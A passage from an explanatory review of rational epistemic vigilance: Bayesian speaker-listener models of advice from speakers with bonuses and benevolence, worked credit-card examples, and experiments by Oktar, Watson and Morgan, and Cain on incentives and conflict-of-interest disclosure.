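This last line does not reward truth for its own sake, and Sumers and colleagues found in simulations that this omission made a large difference. Their listener had to choose one of three objects, each worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The speaker knew all of these values but could send only one message, such as "blue is worth −2". Speakers whose goal was to inform always told the truth, and their listeners earned 0.54 on average. Speakers who cared about the listener's reward told the truth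 only 36% of the time, and their listeners earned 1.28. For instance, they would say that circles were worth 2 rather than 1 to make the listener more likely to choose a circle when it was the best of the three objects. The exaggeration could mislead the listener in later choices, and the speakers became more truthful when they considered a wider range of choices.

A speaker can therefore care about you completely and still tell you things that aren't true. Real speakers seem to be more scrupulous. In two experiments, *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) found that people wanted their listeners to have true beliefs as well as make good decisions, and made graded trade-offs when the two goals conflicted.

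### Adding self-interest

All of these speakers act in the listener's interest. Some earlier RSA models gave the speaker more than one goal. *Social reasoning about social reasoning* describes a politeness model in which the speaker puts weight φ on being informative and 1 − φ on making the listener feel good, but this version leaves out deception.

Oktar and colleagues instead give the speaker and the listener separate rewards. R_L(a) is what the listener gains from action a, and R_S(a) is what the speaker gains if the listener takes it. In a trial, for example, the listener might be a juror deciding whether to acquit. The defendant gains from an acquittal whether or not they are guilty, while an eyewitness has little or nothing to gain. The speaker tries to maximise a weighted average of the two rewards:

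R_Joint(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

The weight λ measures the speaker's benevolence. When λ is 1, the speaker cares only about the listener's interests. When λ is 0, the speaker cares only about their own interests but has no wish to harm the listener.

The speaker then chooses what to say by the softmax rule, on the assumption that the listener is naive and will believe them:

P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) ∝ exp{β_S × Σ_a R_Joint(a) × π_L0(a | u)}

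The vigilant listener knows that the speaker chooses in this way and reasons backwards from the utterance. They want to learn R_L, but they may also be unsure what the speaker gains and how much the speaker cares. So they consider every combination of motives, work out how likely each one makes the utterance, and add up the results, weighted by how probable each combination was to begin with:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P(R_L) × Σ_{R_S} Σ_λ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(λ)

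Oktar and colleagues omit the two sums from the formula but say that the listener marginalises over the speaker's motives, which means the same thing. If the listener already knows the bonus and how much the speaker cares, there is only one combination to consider, so the sums disappear.

### What a bonus does to a recommendation

This example simplifies the model, uses invented numbers, and does not come from Oktar and colleagues. Suppose there are only two credit cards, DoubleCash and a rival, and you think each is equally likely to be the better one for you. Let d be how much more DoubleCash is worth to you than the rival, with d = +1 if DoubleCash is better and d = −1 if it is worse. The speaker gets a bonus b, in the same units, if you take DoubleCash and no bonus if you take the rival. The speaker has to recommend one of the cards and expects you to take it.

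Compared with recommending the rival, recommending DoubleCash is worth λd + (1 − λ)b to the speaker. With β_S at 4, the softmax rule becomes:

P(recommends DoubleCash) = 1 / (1 + exp{−4[λd + (1 − λ)b]})

Suppose a stranger has a λ of 0.2 and no bonus. If DoubleCash is better, the term in square brackets is 0.2 and the stranger recommends it with probability 0.69. If it is worse, the term is −0.2 and the probability is 0.31. After the recommendation, your belief that DoubleCash is better is 0.69/(0.69 + 0.31), or 69%. With a bonus of 1, the term is 1.0 if the card is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The stranger is then very likely to recommend DoubleCash either way, so your belief is only 52%.

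| Speaker | Bonus | Recommends if better | Recommends if worse | Likelihood ratio | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.2 | 69% |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 52% |
| Friend (λ = 0.8) | 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 24.5 | 96% |
| Friend (λ = 0.8) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 11.8 | 92% |

The same bonus lowers your belief in what the stranger says by 17 percentage points, but in what the friend says by only 4. Oktar and colleagues call this interaction between benevolence and incentive the key prediction of their model. A speaker would rather you took the worse card whenever (1 − λ)b is greater than λ, which requires a bonus above 0.25 for the stranger and above 4 for the friend.

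Part of the interaction comes from measuring belief in percentages. The bonus roughly halves the likelihood ratio for both speakers, but the friend's recommendation was such strong evidence that your belief stays high even after the halving. The pattern also reverses for very selfish speakers. Someone with a λ of 0 and no bonus doesn't care which card you take and picks one at random, so a bonus can't make their advice any less useful. In this example the bonus lowers your belief most when λ is in the middle of its range. If λ is 0.5, your belief falls from 88% to 66%.

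### Explaining away

Now suppose you don't know whether the stranger is getting a bonus, and both possibilities are equally likely. When they recommend DoubleCash, your belief that it is better rises from 50% to 58%. Your belief that they are getting a bonus also rises, from 50% to 66%, because people with a bonus recommend the card more often.

If you then learn that there is a bonus, your belief that DoubleCash is the better card drops to 52%. If you learn that there isn't one, it rises to 69%. The drop is another case of explaining away, like the one in which you learned that an acquaintance had only been guessing. In the same way, evidence about the card changes your belief that there is a bonus. If you learned from an independent review that DoubleCash was the better card, that belief would fall from 66% to 59%, and if you learned that it was the worse card, it would rise to 75%.

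Oktar and colleagues compare this to seeing water on your window and then noticing that the sprinkler is on. You become less confident that it is raining, even if the sprinkler comes on at random. Likewise, an incentive can explain away advice without a conflict of interest in the usual sense. The company may pay the same bonus whether or not the card suits you, so the speaker doesn't have to gain at your expense.

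### Learning how much the speaker cares

The same equations can tell you about the speaker. If λ is the unknown that interests you, you sum over the rewards instead:

P(λ | u) ∝ P(λ) × Σ_{R_L} Σ_{R_S} P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_L) × P(R_S)

Suppose a new neighbour is equally likely to be as caring as the friend above (λ = 0.8) or as selfish as the stranger (λ = 0.2). Starting from 50%, the table shows how likely you should think the neighbour is to be the caring type.

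| What you observe | No bonus | Bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour recommends DoubleCash | 50% | 36% |
| Neighbour recommends it and it proves better | 58% | 50% |
| Neighbour recommends it and it proves worse | 11% | 8% |
| Neighbour recommends the rival | 50% | 90% |

If DoubleCash pays the neighbour a bonus, good advice gives you no information about their character, because both types would have recommended the better card with the same probability. But a neighbour who gives up the bonus by recommending the rival card is very probably the caring type, and you can infer this before you know which card was better.

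You learn about the card and the neighbour at the same time. If you know about the bonus but not λ, a recommendation for DoubleCash raises your belief in it to 66%. This is below 72%, the midpoint between 52% for a selfish neighbour and 92% for a caring one, because the recommendation itself makes it more likely that the neighbour is selfish. This resembles the joint updating in Bovens and Hartmann's model, except that here the size of the bonus determines how much trust the speaker loses.

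### When the speaker's gain is also good news for you

The examples so far assume that the bonus is unrelated to the quality of the card. That often isn't the case. The company might split the bonus between the two of you, or pay large bonuses only on cards that nobody would otherwise want. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* adds a parameter ρ, between −1 and 1, for how closely the two rewards go together. With R_L equal to 1 if the option is good for the listener and 0 if it is not, and x as the speaker's reward on a scale from 0 to 1:

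P(R_L = 1 | R_S = x) = (1 − ρ) × 0.5 + ρ × x, if ρ is 0 or more

P(R_L = 1 | R_S = x) = (1 − |ρ|) × 0.5 + |ρ| × (1 − x), if ρ is below 0

When ρ is 0, the speaker's reward is unrelated to yours, so the probability is 0.5 whatever the bonus is. When ρ is 1, the probability equals x, so the option is certain to be good for you if the speaker's reward is 1.

Return to the two cards and the stranger with a λ of 0.2, and set ρ to 0.6. If there is no bonus, the chance that DoubleCash is better is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, before the stranger has said a word. If there is a bonus of 1, the chance is 80%. The stranger's recommendation then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratios in the earlier table:

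| ρ | Bonus | Belief before the recommendation | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 69% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 20% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 80% | 81% |
| −0.6 | 0 | 80% | 90% |
| −0.6 | 1 | 20% | 21% |

With a positive correlation, the bonus raises your final belief from 36% to 81%. A listener who always discounted advice because of the speaker's incentive would wrongly lower their belief. Nearly all of the increase comes from what you learn about the card from the bonus itself. The recommendation adds only one percentage point when there is a bonus, because the stranger would have made it anyway. The model therefore doesn't imply that a paid stranger is a better witness when you share in the reward.

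The last two rows represent a company that pays people to push its worst cards. Here the bonus lowers your belief from 90% to 21%, well below what it would be if the bonus were unrelated to quality.

### The published versions

In their 2024 simulation, Oktar and colleagues used three actions instead of two cards. Each action was worth 0 or 1 to the speaker and 0 or 1 to the listener, independently and with equal probability. The speaker had to choose one of six utterances, each assigning a value of 0 or 1 to one action. Both β_S and β_L were 10. With these settings, a naive listener who hears "a0 is worth 1" takes action a0 about 99% of the time.

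Oktar and colleagues had the speaker say exactly that, and varied the vigilant listener's beliefs about the speaker. The higher λ was, the closer the listener came to believing the statement. Belief fell as the speaker's own reward from a0 rose, but only slightly for highly altruistic speakers.

Even when λ is 1, the listener doesn't completely believe the speaker. Putting the published settings into the equations gives a belief of about 92%. Almost all of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that all three actions are worthless to the listener. In that case nothing the speaker says can help or harm the listener, and because the model doesn't penalize lying, the speaker has no reason to avoid saying that a0 is worth 1.

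For the larger study in 2025, the researchers had to turn the equations into predictions about people's ratings. The prediction they used was the probability that the recommended option was worth 1 to the listener while the alternative was worth 0. Because the two options can also be equally good or equally bad, this probability starts at 25% when the rewards are independent, rather than at 50% as in the two-card example. They estimated three parameters from the data:

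- β_S, which governs how reliably the speaker picks the most useful thing to say.
- β_L0, which governs how reliably the naive listener acts on it.
- κ, an exponent that turns a participant's rating of the speaker's benevolence into λ^κ.

The exponent allows for people using the rating scale unevenly. If κ were 2, for example, a rating of 0.8 would count as 0.64 and a rating of 0.5 as 0.25, so the rating would fall more for middling speakers than for trusted ones. When rewards were correlated, the researchers needed two more parameters to convert participants' answers about the correlation into values of ρ. They didn't set any of these five parameters in advance based on what a rational listener should assume. The theory does fix the form of the equations, including how λ and R_S combine in the joint reward.

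### A speaker who expects to be believed

The speaker in this model plans for a naive listener, whom Wu and colleagues describe as "non-vigilant" and "purely literal", but the actual listener is vigilant. If speakers know that people are suspicious of bonuses, they are mistaken to plan this way, and the listener's inferences depend on their doing so.

The investment adviser from the discussion of cheap talk could offset any correction you made for their bias, which left you with only a vague "high" or "low". The rational vigilance model includes your first correction but not the adviser's response to it, so it can overstate how much a listener can learn from a biased speaker who knows the listener is suspicious.

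The choice between two cards raises fewer problems. The stranger with a bonus of 1 always wants you to take DoubleCash, so you can't learn anything from cheap talk, and the 52% in the table is already close to what you would get with no information. The friend with the same bonus still wants you to have the better card, so they have no reason to mislead you, even if they foresee your doubts.

Degen notes that the reasoning in RSA models can go to any depth, and *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) analyses what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity. According to *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), the levels researchers study most include a speaker who reasons about a pragmatic listener. That speaker reasons one step further than the speaker in the vigilance model.

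Stopping early may still describe people fairly well. *Under the Influence* cites a 2026 study by Fang and colleagues as evidence that listeners are not vigilant about the inferences that speakers can exploit when each reasons about the other. Stopping early is harder to defend as an account of what an ideal listener should do, because a speaker who understood vigilance, rather than expecting to be believed anyway, would try to look more benevolent. In the two-card example, convincing you that their λ is 0.8 rather than 0.2 would raise the value of a paid recommendation from 52% to 92%. Wu and colleagues mention that successful manipulators get around vigilance by building relationships and appealing to reciprocity.

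The speaker is also limited to asserting that an option is good or bad, and can't mention a low interest rate while leaving out the annual fee. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, addresses speakers who mislead by selecting true facts.

### A speaker who knows the truth

The speaker in the model knows R_L, what each option is really worth to the listener. This assumption is more reasonable in the credit-card story, where the speaker says they have done a lot of research, but plenty of people recommend products after doing very little. Wu and colleagues say that a general benchmark would need to combine rational models of motivation and competence.

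RSA can already represent an unsure speaker. As Scontras and colleagues explain, the speaker can choose an utterance by its average utility over the states they think possible. Applying this to the two cards shows why it isn't enough to judge competence and motives separately. Suppose the friend with a λ of 0.8 identifies the better card only 75% of the time, and knows this. Without a bonus, their recommendation raises your belief to 67%, compared with 96% for the fully informed friend. With the bonus, your belief rises to 62%.

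The bonus also sways an unsure friend more, even if they are just as benevolent. When the evidence points to the rival, a friend who is certain of it still recommends DoubleCash for the bonus 8% of the time. One who is only 75% sure does so 31% of the time, because they think there is a fair chance that the paid recommendation is right.

### What the listener brings to the calculation

A vigilant listener needs priors over the speaker's reward, the speaker's benevolence and the relation between the speaker's reward and the listener's, and the equations don't supply them. Suppose two people hear the same neighbour recommend DoubleCash for a bonus of 1. One thinks there is an 80% chance that the neighbour is the caring type, and the other thinks 20%. The first ends up 80% confident in the card and the second 57%, though both have followed the model correctly.

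Oktar and colleagues suggest that this could help explain political polarisation. If partisans assume that speakers on the other side are selfish, the same testimony will change the two sides' beliefs by different amounts, whether or not the assumption is correct.

The size of the listener's stake also matters, but the published versions hold it fixed by making each option worth either 0 or 1 to the listener. In the two-card example, the stranger with a λ of 0.2 and a bonus of 1 leaves you at 52%. If choosing the wrong card did you five times as much harm, you would end up at 76%, because even a mostly selfish stranger would hesitate to do that much harm for the same bonus. A patient might reasonably trust a paid doctor more about a drug that could kill them than about one that could only waste their money. A listener who scored the worse choice 0 and the better choice 1 for both drugs would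 miss this difference.

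## Experiments on people: advice from speakers with known rewards

The rational vigilance model predicts that a recommendation will influence people less when the speaker gets a bonus for it, and that this effect will be smaller when the speaker cares about them. To test this, Oktar and colleagues told people exactly what various speakers stood to gain and asked them to judge the advice.

### A pilot with 77 people

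In the 2024 study, each participant read four versions of the credit-card story, in which a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended DoubleCash. Participants rated the card from 1 ("Much worse than other cards") to 7 ("Much better than other cards"). Then they learned what a referral bonus was and rated the card again, supposing in turn that the speaker would get $0, $10, $100 and $1,000. Finally, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much each speaker cared about them and how good it would be to receive each bonus.

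Ratings of how much the speaker cared rose by about 21 points with each step from stranger to partner. Ratings of how good the bonus seemed rose by about 29 points with each step up in its size, so people treated going from $100 to $1,000 as roughly the same improvement as going from $10 to $100.

Participants thought the card was better when the speaker seemed more caring, and worse when the bonus was larger. The bonus also made less difference when the speaker seemed more caring. The model predicts this interaction, but 77 people were barely enough to detect it. The coefficient was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.09.

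When the speaker was a stranger, average ratings fell below the midpoint of the scale, meaning participants suspected the card was worse than its rivals. Oktar and colleagues had not explored this possibility in their simulation, but it makes sense if participants took the bonus as a bad sign about the card. The researchers had also not yet fitted the model to participants' answers, so the pilot could show only that ratings moved in the predicted directions.

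### Three scenarios and 626 people

The larger follow-up, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, is a July 2025 preprint that does not seem to have appeared in a journal. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data, and they recruited enough people to have at least a 98% chance of detecting the interaction at a significance threshold of .001.

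Experiment 1 had 626 participants living in the United States. Each saw one of three scenarios, about a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. Every scenario combined four speakers with four incentives, such as a commission on the house, so each participant made 16 ratings. Wu and colleagues later gave the same scenarios to language models.

The researchers changed the question slightly, asking participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that "The DoubleCash card is a much better choice for me than other cards." A low rating on this scale is harder to interpret than one in the pilot, because participants should disagree with the statement whether they think the card is about average or terrible.

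The researchers excluded 34 people who finished in under three minutes, 36 who failed an attention check and 44 who did not recognise that a clearly better reward, such as a 5% commission instead of none, was better for the speaker. The last exclusion is reasonable for studying how people use incentives they have understood, but it means the results don't cover people who overlook or misunderstand incentives. Such mistakes may be a common reason people are misled in ordinary life.

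As in the pilot, people believed caring speakers more, and they believed speakers less as the incentive grew. The evidence for an interaction between caring and incentive was much stronger, with a t statistic of 16 compared with 2.3 in the pilot. When the researchers ran the same regression on the model's predictions instead of people's ratings, they found the same three effects.

### How the researchers fitted the model

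The model needs values for the speaker's benevolence and incentive to make a prediction. The researchers took both from each participant's sliders, rounding benevolence to the nearest tenth and the incentive to the nearest quarter. A slider at 84 became 0.8 for benevolence but 0.75 for an incentive. Participants set the sliders after judging the advice, so some may have adjusted them to fit their earlier judgments.

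The other three parameters are the speaker's reliability (β_S), the naive listener's reliability (β_L0), and the exponent κ. The researchers could not measure these by asking participants, so they fitted them to the participants' ratings.

This gives the model some room to fit whatever people do, but not unlimited room. Take the two-card example, with the stranger whose λ is 0.2 and a bonus of 1:

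| β_S | Belief with no bonus | Belief with the bonus | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 53% | 2 |
| 4 | 69% | 52% | 17 |
| 10 | 88% | 50% | 38 |

A researcher who can choose β_S after seeing the data can fit the model both to people who hardly react to a bonus and to people who react strongly. But as long as the bonus is unrelated to the quality of the card, no value of β_S makes belief go up when the bonus does, so the model could not have fit the data if people had believed better-paid speakers more.

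*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* compares the fitted model's average predictions with people's average ratings across the 16 combinations of speaker and incentive. The correlations were .96 for the credit card scenario, .94 for real estate and .99 for the medical scenario.

Averaging hides disagreement and noise, so the researchers also compared the model with each participant separately. The correlation was positive for 85% of participants and zero or negative for the rest. The mean was .60 and the median .74, a respectable fit for 16 ratings on a seven-point scale.

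These correlations don't show that people trusted the speakers by the right amount. The model gives the probability that the recommended option is good and the alternative is not, but people gave ratings from 1 to 7, and no particular rating corresponds to a probability of, say, 25%. The results concern only which speakers people believed more and how large the effects of the bonuses were relative to each other.

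### A simpler rule that fits about as well

People might produce this pattern without reasoning about why speakers say what they say. The researchers considered a linear heuristic, on which belief in the advice is just benevolence minus incentive:

belief ≈ λ − R_S

Suppose you give your partner a benevolence of 0.9 and a stranger 0.2, and a $100 bonus counts as 0.5. The bonus lowers the heuristic's score for your partner's advice from 0.9 to 0.4, and its score for the stranger's advice from 0.2 to −0.3. A score below zero can't be a probability, but the researchers could still test whether higher scores went with higher ratings. In the 1970s, Michael Birnbaum and colleagues found that rules making similar predictions described how people combine information from sources of varying credibility.

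In Experiment 1, the heuristic had a better Akaike Information Criterion (AIC) score than the Bayesian model (31,772 versus 32,432, where lower is better). AIC favours models that make the observed data more probable and penalises them for each fitted parameter.

Only six points of this 659-point gap come from AIC's penalty of two points per parameter, since the Bayesian model has three parameters and the heuristic has none. The rest comes from the heuristic's better fit, but it is spread over about 10,000 ratings, so the heuristic made a typical rating about 3% more probable than the Bayesian model did. The heuristic explained 31.9% of the variance in the ratings and the Bayesian model 31.7%. The researchers conclude that many tiny differences added up to a large gap in AIC, which seems right. Even so, someone who only wanted to predict how a person would rate the next recommendation would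 have had no reason to use the more complicated model.

The heuristic wrongly implies that a bonus reduces people's belief in every speaker by the same amount, 0.5 for both your partner and the stranger in the example above. The researchers calculated difference scores, such as how much a participant's rating changed when a speaker's bonus went from $0 to $10. A difference score removes the participant's general trust in the speaker and leaves only their reaction to the money. The Bayesian model fit these scores better than the heuristic did, with a lower AIC (12,489 against 12,672).

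The researchers had planned the test for the interaction in advance, but not either of these AIC comparisons. Someone who prefers the heuristic could object that the Bayesian model won only on the measure best suited to it. But the interaction was the model's most distinctive prediction from the start, and a rule that subtracts one number from another cannot produce it.

Experiment 1 could do little to separate the two accounts, because their predictions had a correlation of .85. When the speaker's reward is unrelated to yours, both imply that you should believe caring speakers more and well-paid speakers less. This also makes the correlations of .94 to .99 somewhat less impressive, since many rules with those two features would put the 16 combinations in nearly the same order.

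### When the bonus is also good news for the listener

The two accounts come apart when the speaker gains only if you do too. The heuristic still subtracts the incentive, whereas the Bayesian model now treats a large incentive as a sign that the option is good. Experiment 2 used the same scenarios with small changes to create this situation:

- The card company split the referral bonus equally between the person recommending the card and the person signing up.
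- Good houses that had to sell urgently came with both a high commission and a steep discount.
- Drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients.

Before participants judged any advice, the researchers asked them whether a large reward for the speaker would benefit them, on a nine-point scale from certain benefit to certain cost. The researchers then told participants whether they were right, explained again why the rewards went together, and repeated the question. They used the answers to set ρ, the model's parameter for how closely the two rewards are related. They searched over possible values and chose a low ρ for participants who thought the link was weak and a higher one for those who thought it was strong.

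The final sample had 555 people. Their ratings now rose with the speaker's incentive, as the Bayesian model predicted:

| Measure of fit in Experiment 2 | Bayesian model | Linear heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with average ratings, credit card | .96 | −.59 |
| Correlation with average ratings, real estate | .96 | −.21 |
| Correlation with average ratings, medical | .96 | −.49 |
| Mean correlation with one person's ratings | .41 | −.16 |
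| People with a positive correlation | 78% | 35% |
| AIC (lower is better) | 30,334 | 30,744 |

The researchers preregistered this AIC comparison. AIC penalized the Bayesian model for two extra parameters, the low and the high ρ. The researchers searched for these separately in each scenario, so arguably the penalty should have covered six parameters, but that would have added only eight points to the model's score, and it won by 411 points.

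The heuristic's correlations look very poor, but they are imprecise because each scenario has only 16 averages. In the real estate scenario, the confidence interval runs from −.64 to .32, so the data are consistent with no correlation between the heuristic and people's judgments as well as with a negative one.

The Bayesian model did not predict one pattern. In the credit-card scenario, a larger bonus raised ratings more when the speaker was closer to the participant. The researchers suggest that people may doubt a stranger's word about how the bonus works but believe a friend who says they will share it. The model couldn't represent this difference because the researchers had asked each participant about the link between the rewards only once, not separately for each speaker. The pattern did not appear with houses or prescriptions, possibly because professionals have more to lose by lying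 about them.

### What the shared-reward test leaves open

The data do not quite establish the claim in the study's abstract that incentives "increased trust" when rewards were shared. If your neighbour gets $1,000 for signing you up for a card and has to split it with you, you get $500, which makes the card a better choice whether or not you trust your neighbour. Similarly, a steep discount makes a house a good deal even if you ignore the agent. In the two-card example with correlated rewards, the bonus itself also accounted for nearly all of the rise in belief.

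Experiment 2 had no group that learned about the reward but heard no recommendation, so its results cannot separate trust in the speaker from good news about the product. They do show that people consider what an incentive means rather than discounting all paid advice, which was the researchers' main question.

The medical scenario is also odd because a payment that depends on past success with patients is evidence of the doctor's competence, which the model leaves out. The model can still match the ratings by treating the payment as a sign that the prescription is good for the patient, but people may have arrived at those ratings by thinking about the doctor's skill.

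The researchers also excluded more people this time. They dropped one who finished too quickly, 47 who failed an attention check, 65 who misjudged which rewards were better for the speaker, and 83 who had not understood that the speaker's reward and their own went together. The last group amounts to about one person for every seven who remained. The researchers had registered the rule for excluding them in advance, and there is little point in testing how people use information they haven't taken in. But these people had read an explanation of the link, and the researchers had corrected them if they got it wrong. Real commissions seldom come with an explanation, so the share of people who miss such a link is probably larger outside an experiment.

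Both experiments used imaginary advice, so no participant stood to lose money on a card or take the wrong drug. Every vignette stated the speaker's incentive outright. Each participant judged all 16 combinations in a row, which made it fairly obvious that the bonuses were supposed to matter. The results are better evidence of how people reason when someone points out a motive than of whether they would notice it themselves. All participants lived in the United States and took surveys on Prolific, so the researchers call for work in other cultures and settings.

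The most serious objection is that people could have used a different simple rule in each experiment. Adding the incentive to the speaker's benevolence when rewards are shared, and subtracting it when they are not, would produce ratings much like those in both experiments. The researchers raise this objection themselves and accept that the adding rule would do well in Experiment 2. They reply that no single linear rule fits both sets of results, since the effect of the incentive has to be negative in one and positive in the other. People therefore don't follow one fixed rule. The researchers also argue that switching between rules would help people only to the extent that it approximates the Bayesian model's answers.

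The researchers reply by drawing on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a mind has to solve and the procedure it uses to solve it. They offer the Bayesian model as an account of the problem and its correct solution. A person who switched rules at the right moments would be approximating that solution with a procedure that takes little computation.

This is a fair defence of the model as a standard, but accepting it means conceding that the experiments don't show people imagining a speaker who chooses words for a naive listener, which is the process the equations describe. The defence also makes the model harder to refute, since any rule of thumb that works well enough counts as support for it.

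An experiment with a weak link between the rewards could help test whether people switch between two rules, adding the incentive or subtracting it. In the two-card example with ρ set to 0.18, belief in the stranger's recommendation is 61% with or without the bonus. The bonus makes the card more likely to be good but the advice less reliable, and the two effects cancel. For a speaker who cares equally about their own reward and the listener's (λ = 0.5), the same bonus lowers belief from 84% to 74%. Neither rule would produce this pattern, because each changes belief by the same amount for every speaker. If people showed it, their behavior would be much harder to explain as a switch between the rules.

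### Advice compared with a spied answer

In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan (2024) had pairs of real people play an online game with correct answers. In the vignette studies, by contrast, the speakers were fictional and nobody could check whether the card was any good. Watson and Morgan published the full study in *Cognition* in 2025, and Wu and colleagues, who adapted the game for language models, describe how it worked.

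Players had two seconds to work out the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. Player 1 went first, with 20 easy pictures. Player 2 then saw 20 harder pictures that had the same answers. After making a first guess at each, player 2 saw a number from player 1 and could change the guess. For some player 2s, this number was advice that player 1 had chosen to send. Others saw player 1's actual answer, which Watson and Morgan call spying.

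Watson and Morgan also varied the pay. In the cooperative version, both players earned money if at least one of them got the answer right. In the competitive version, only the player with more correct answers earned anything. A third version had a neutral incentive.

Player 1s gave the least honest advice when they were competing, and player 2s were least influenced by what they saw in that condition, whether it was advice or a spied answer. So the listeners were right to be warier of the speakers, who were real people with a reason to lie.

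Player 2s moved 34% of the way from their first guess to the number they saw when it was advice, and 37% of the way when it was an answer they had spied. For example, if your first guess was 0 and you then saw a 10, you would typically have changed your guess to 3.4 if the 10 was advice and to 3.7 if you had spied it. The difference is statistically significant but small.

In the competitive game, an ideal listener would distinguish more sharply than this between advice and spied answers. Player 1 loses nothing by sending false advice but would lose points by giving a false answer, so competition gives the listener a reason to ignore the advice but not to doubt a spied answer.

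People in experiments often make too little use of what others know, even when it would help them. Watson and Morgan wanted to see whether suspicion could explain this, and their results on pay suggest that it explains some of it. But player 2s got only 11 of the 20 first guesses right, and player 1 had seen an easier picture. Player 2s still moved just over a third of the way towards a spied answer, which they knew was not an attempt to persuade them. Much of their reluctance must have come from something other than worry about player 1's motives.

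Player 2s tended to spy when Watson and Morgan let them choose between advice and spying. This is what a vigilant listener should do, since a spied answer is at least as reliable as advice under any of the pay schemes. But in this version of the game, advice influenced the people who chose it more than spied answers influenced the people who spied, which Watson and Morgan had not expected. One possible explanation is that people who ask for advice when they could have spied are unusually trusting to begin with.

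## Experiments and market data: where people fall short of the ideal listener

When Oktar and colleagues told people about a speaker's bonus, people adjusted their trust roughly as the rational vigilance model predicts. Listeners have done worse in games and markets where bad advice cost them money, and when speakers misled them without lying.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Many professions require advisers to disclose conflicts of interest, on the theory that a client who knows about a commission can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this theory with jars of coins. They recruited 147 students and made each an estimator or an adviser. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away, and could earn up to $5 for guessing its value accurately. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held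 between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggestion for an estimator.

Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. For about half of these conflicted advisers, a note in large, bold, underlined type below the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser earned money. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages:

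| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

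Disclosure led conflicted advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. As a result, estimators made significantly larger errors and earned about a fifth less, although the drop in earnings was not quite statistically significant (p = .052).

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure, and examine both further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Some advisers may feel less guilty about misleading a client who has been warned. Others may raise their figure because they expect the client to discount it. This second reason is the cheap-talk problem that the rational vigilance model leaves out.

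It is less clear that the estimators discounted the advice too little. The jars held $18.16 on average, and estimators who knew about the conflict guessed $18.14 on average, though their individual guesses missed by more in both directions than those of estimators who didn't know. Their average was so accurate partly because people underestimate jars of coins. Even the advisers paid for accuracy privately valued the jars at only $15.62, so inflated advice often pushed estimators towards the truth. Cain and colleagues therefore also measured errors against those advisers' private estimates, which reflect what the jars looked to be worth. On that basis, the average error rose from $4.52 without disclosure to $6.20 with it, and the guesses made with disclosure were too high.

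A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using houses near the university that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and conflicted advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, which tended to make their guesses more accurate. Yet Cain reports that disclosure affected the two sides' earnings much as it had with the coins.

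One reason people might correct too little is that a number can influence them even when they know it is slanted. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and told others that it was random. Students gave higher answers after high figures whatever the warning, and the warnings made no significant difference. But the experiment had only 28 students for each type of warning, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

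Clients may also follow advice they don't believe. According to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020), disclosure can make clients feel pressure to comply, because refusing would look like an accusation. They comply less when they can decide out of the adviser's sight. So a patient who takes a drug after hearing about the doctor's consulting fee may still have been vigilant.

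Disclosure worked better in later experiments. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could form reputations, and Church and Kuang found that it worked when listeners could punish bad advice. Sunita Sah argued that disclosure also works in medicine, where professional norms put patients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to identify. Many of Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for instance, knew that the true value lay in a narrow range but recommended a figure outside it. By contrast, a doctor who overprescribes a painkiller may sincerely think that it helps, and the patient may never learn that it doesn't.

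Cain is defending his own experiments here, but Church and Kuang concede much the same point about theirs. In their game, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to pay a penalty if the listener chose to impose sanctions, whereas real investors often can't tell bad advice from bad luck. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make bias worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

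### Stock analysts who rarely say "sell"

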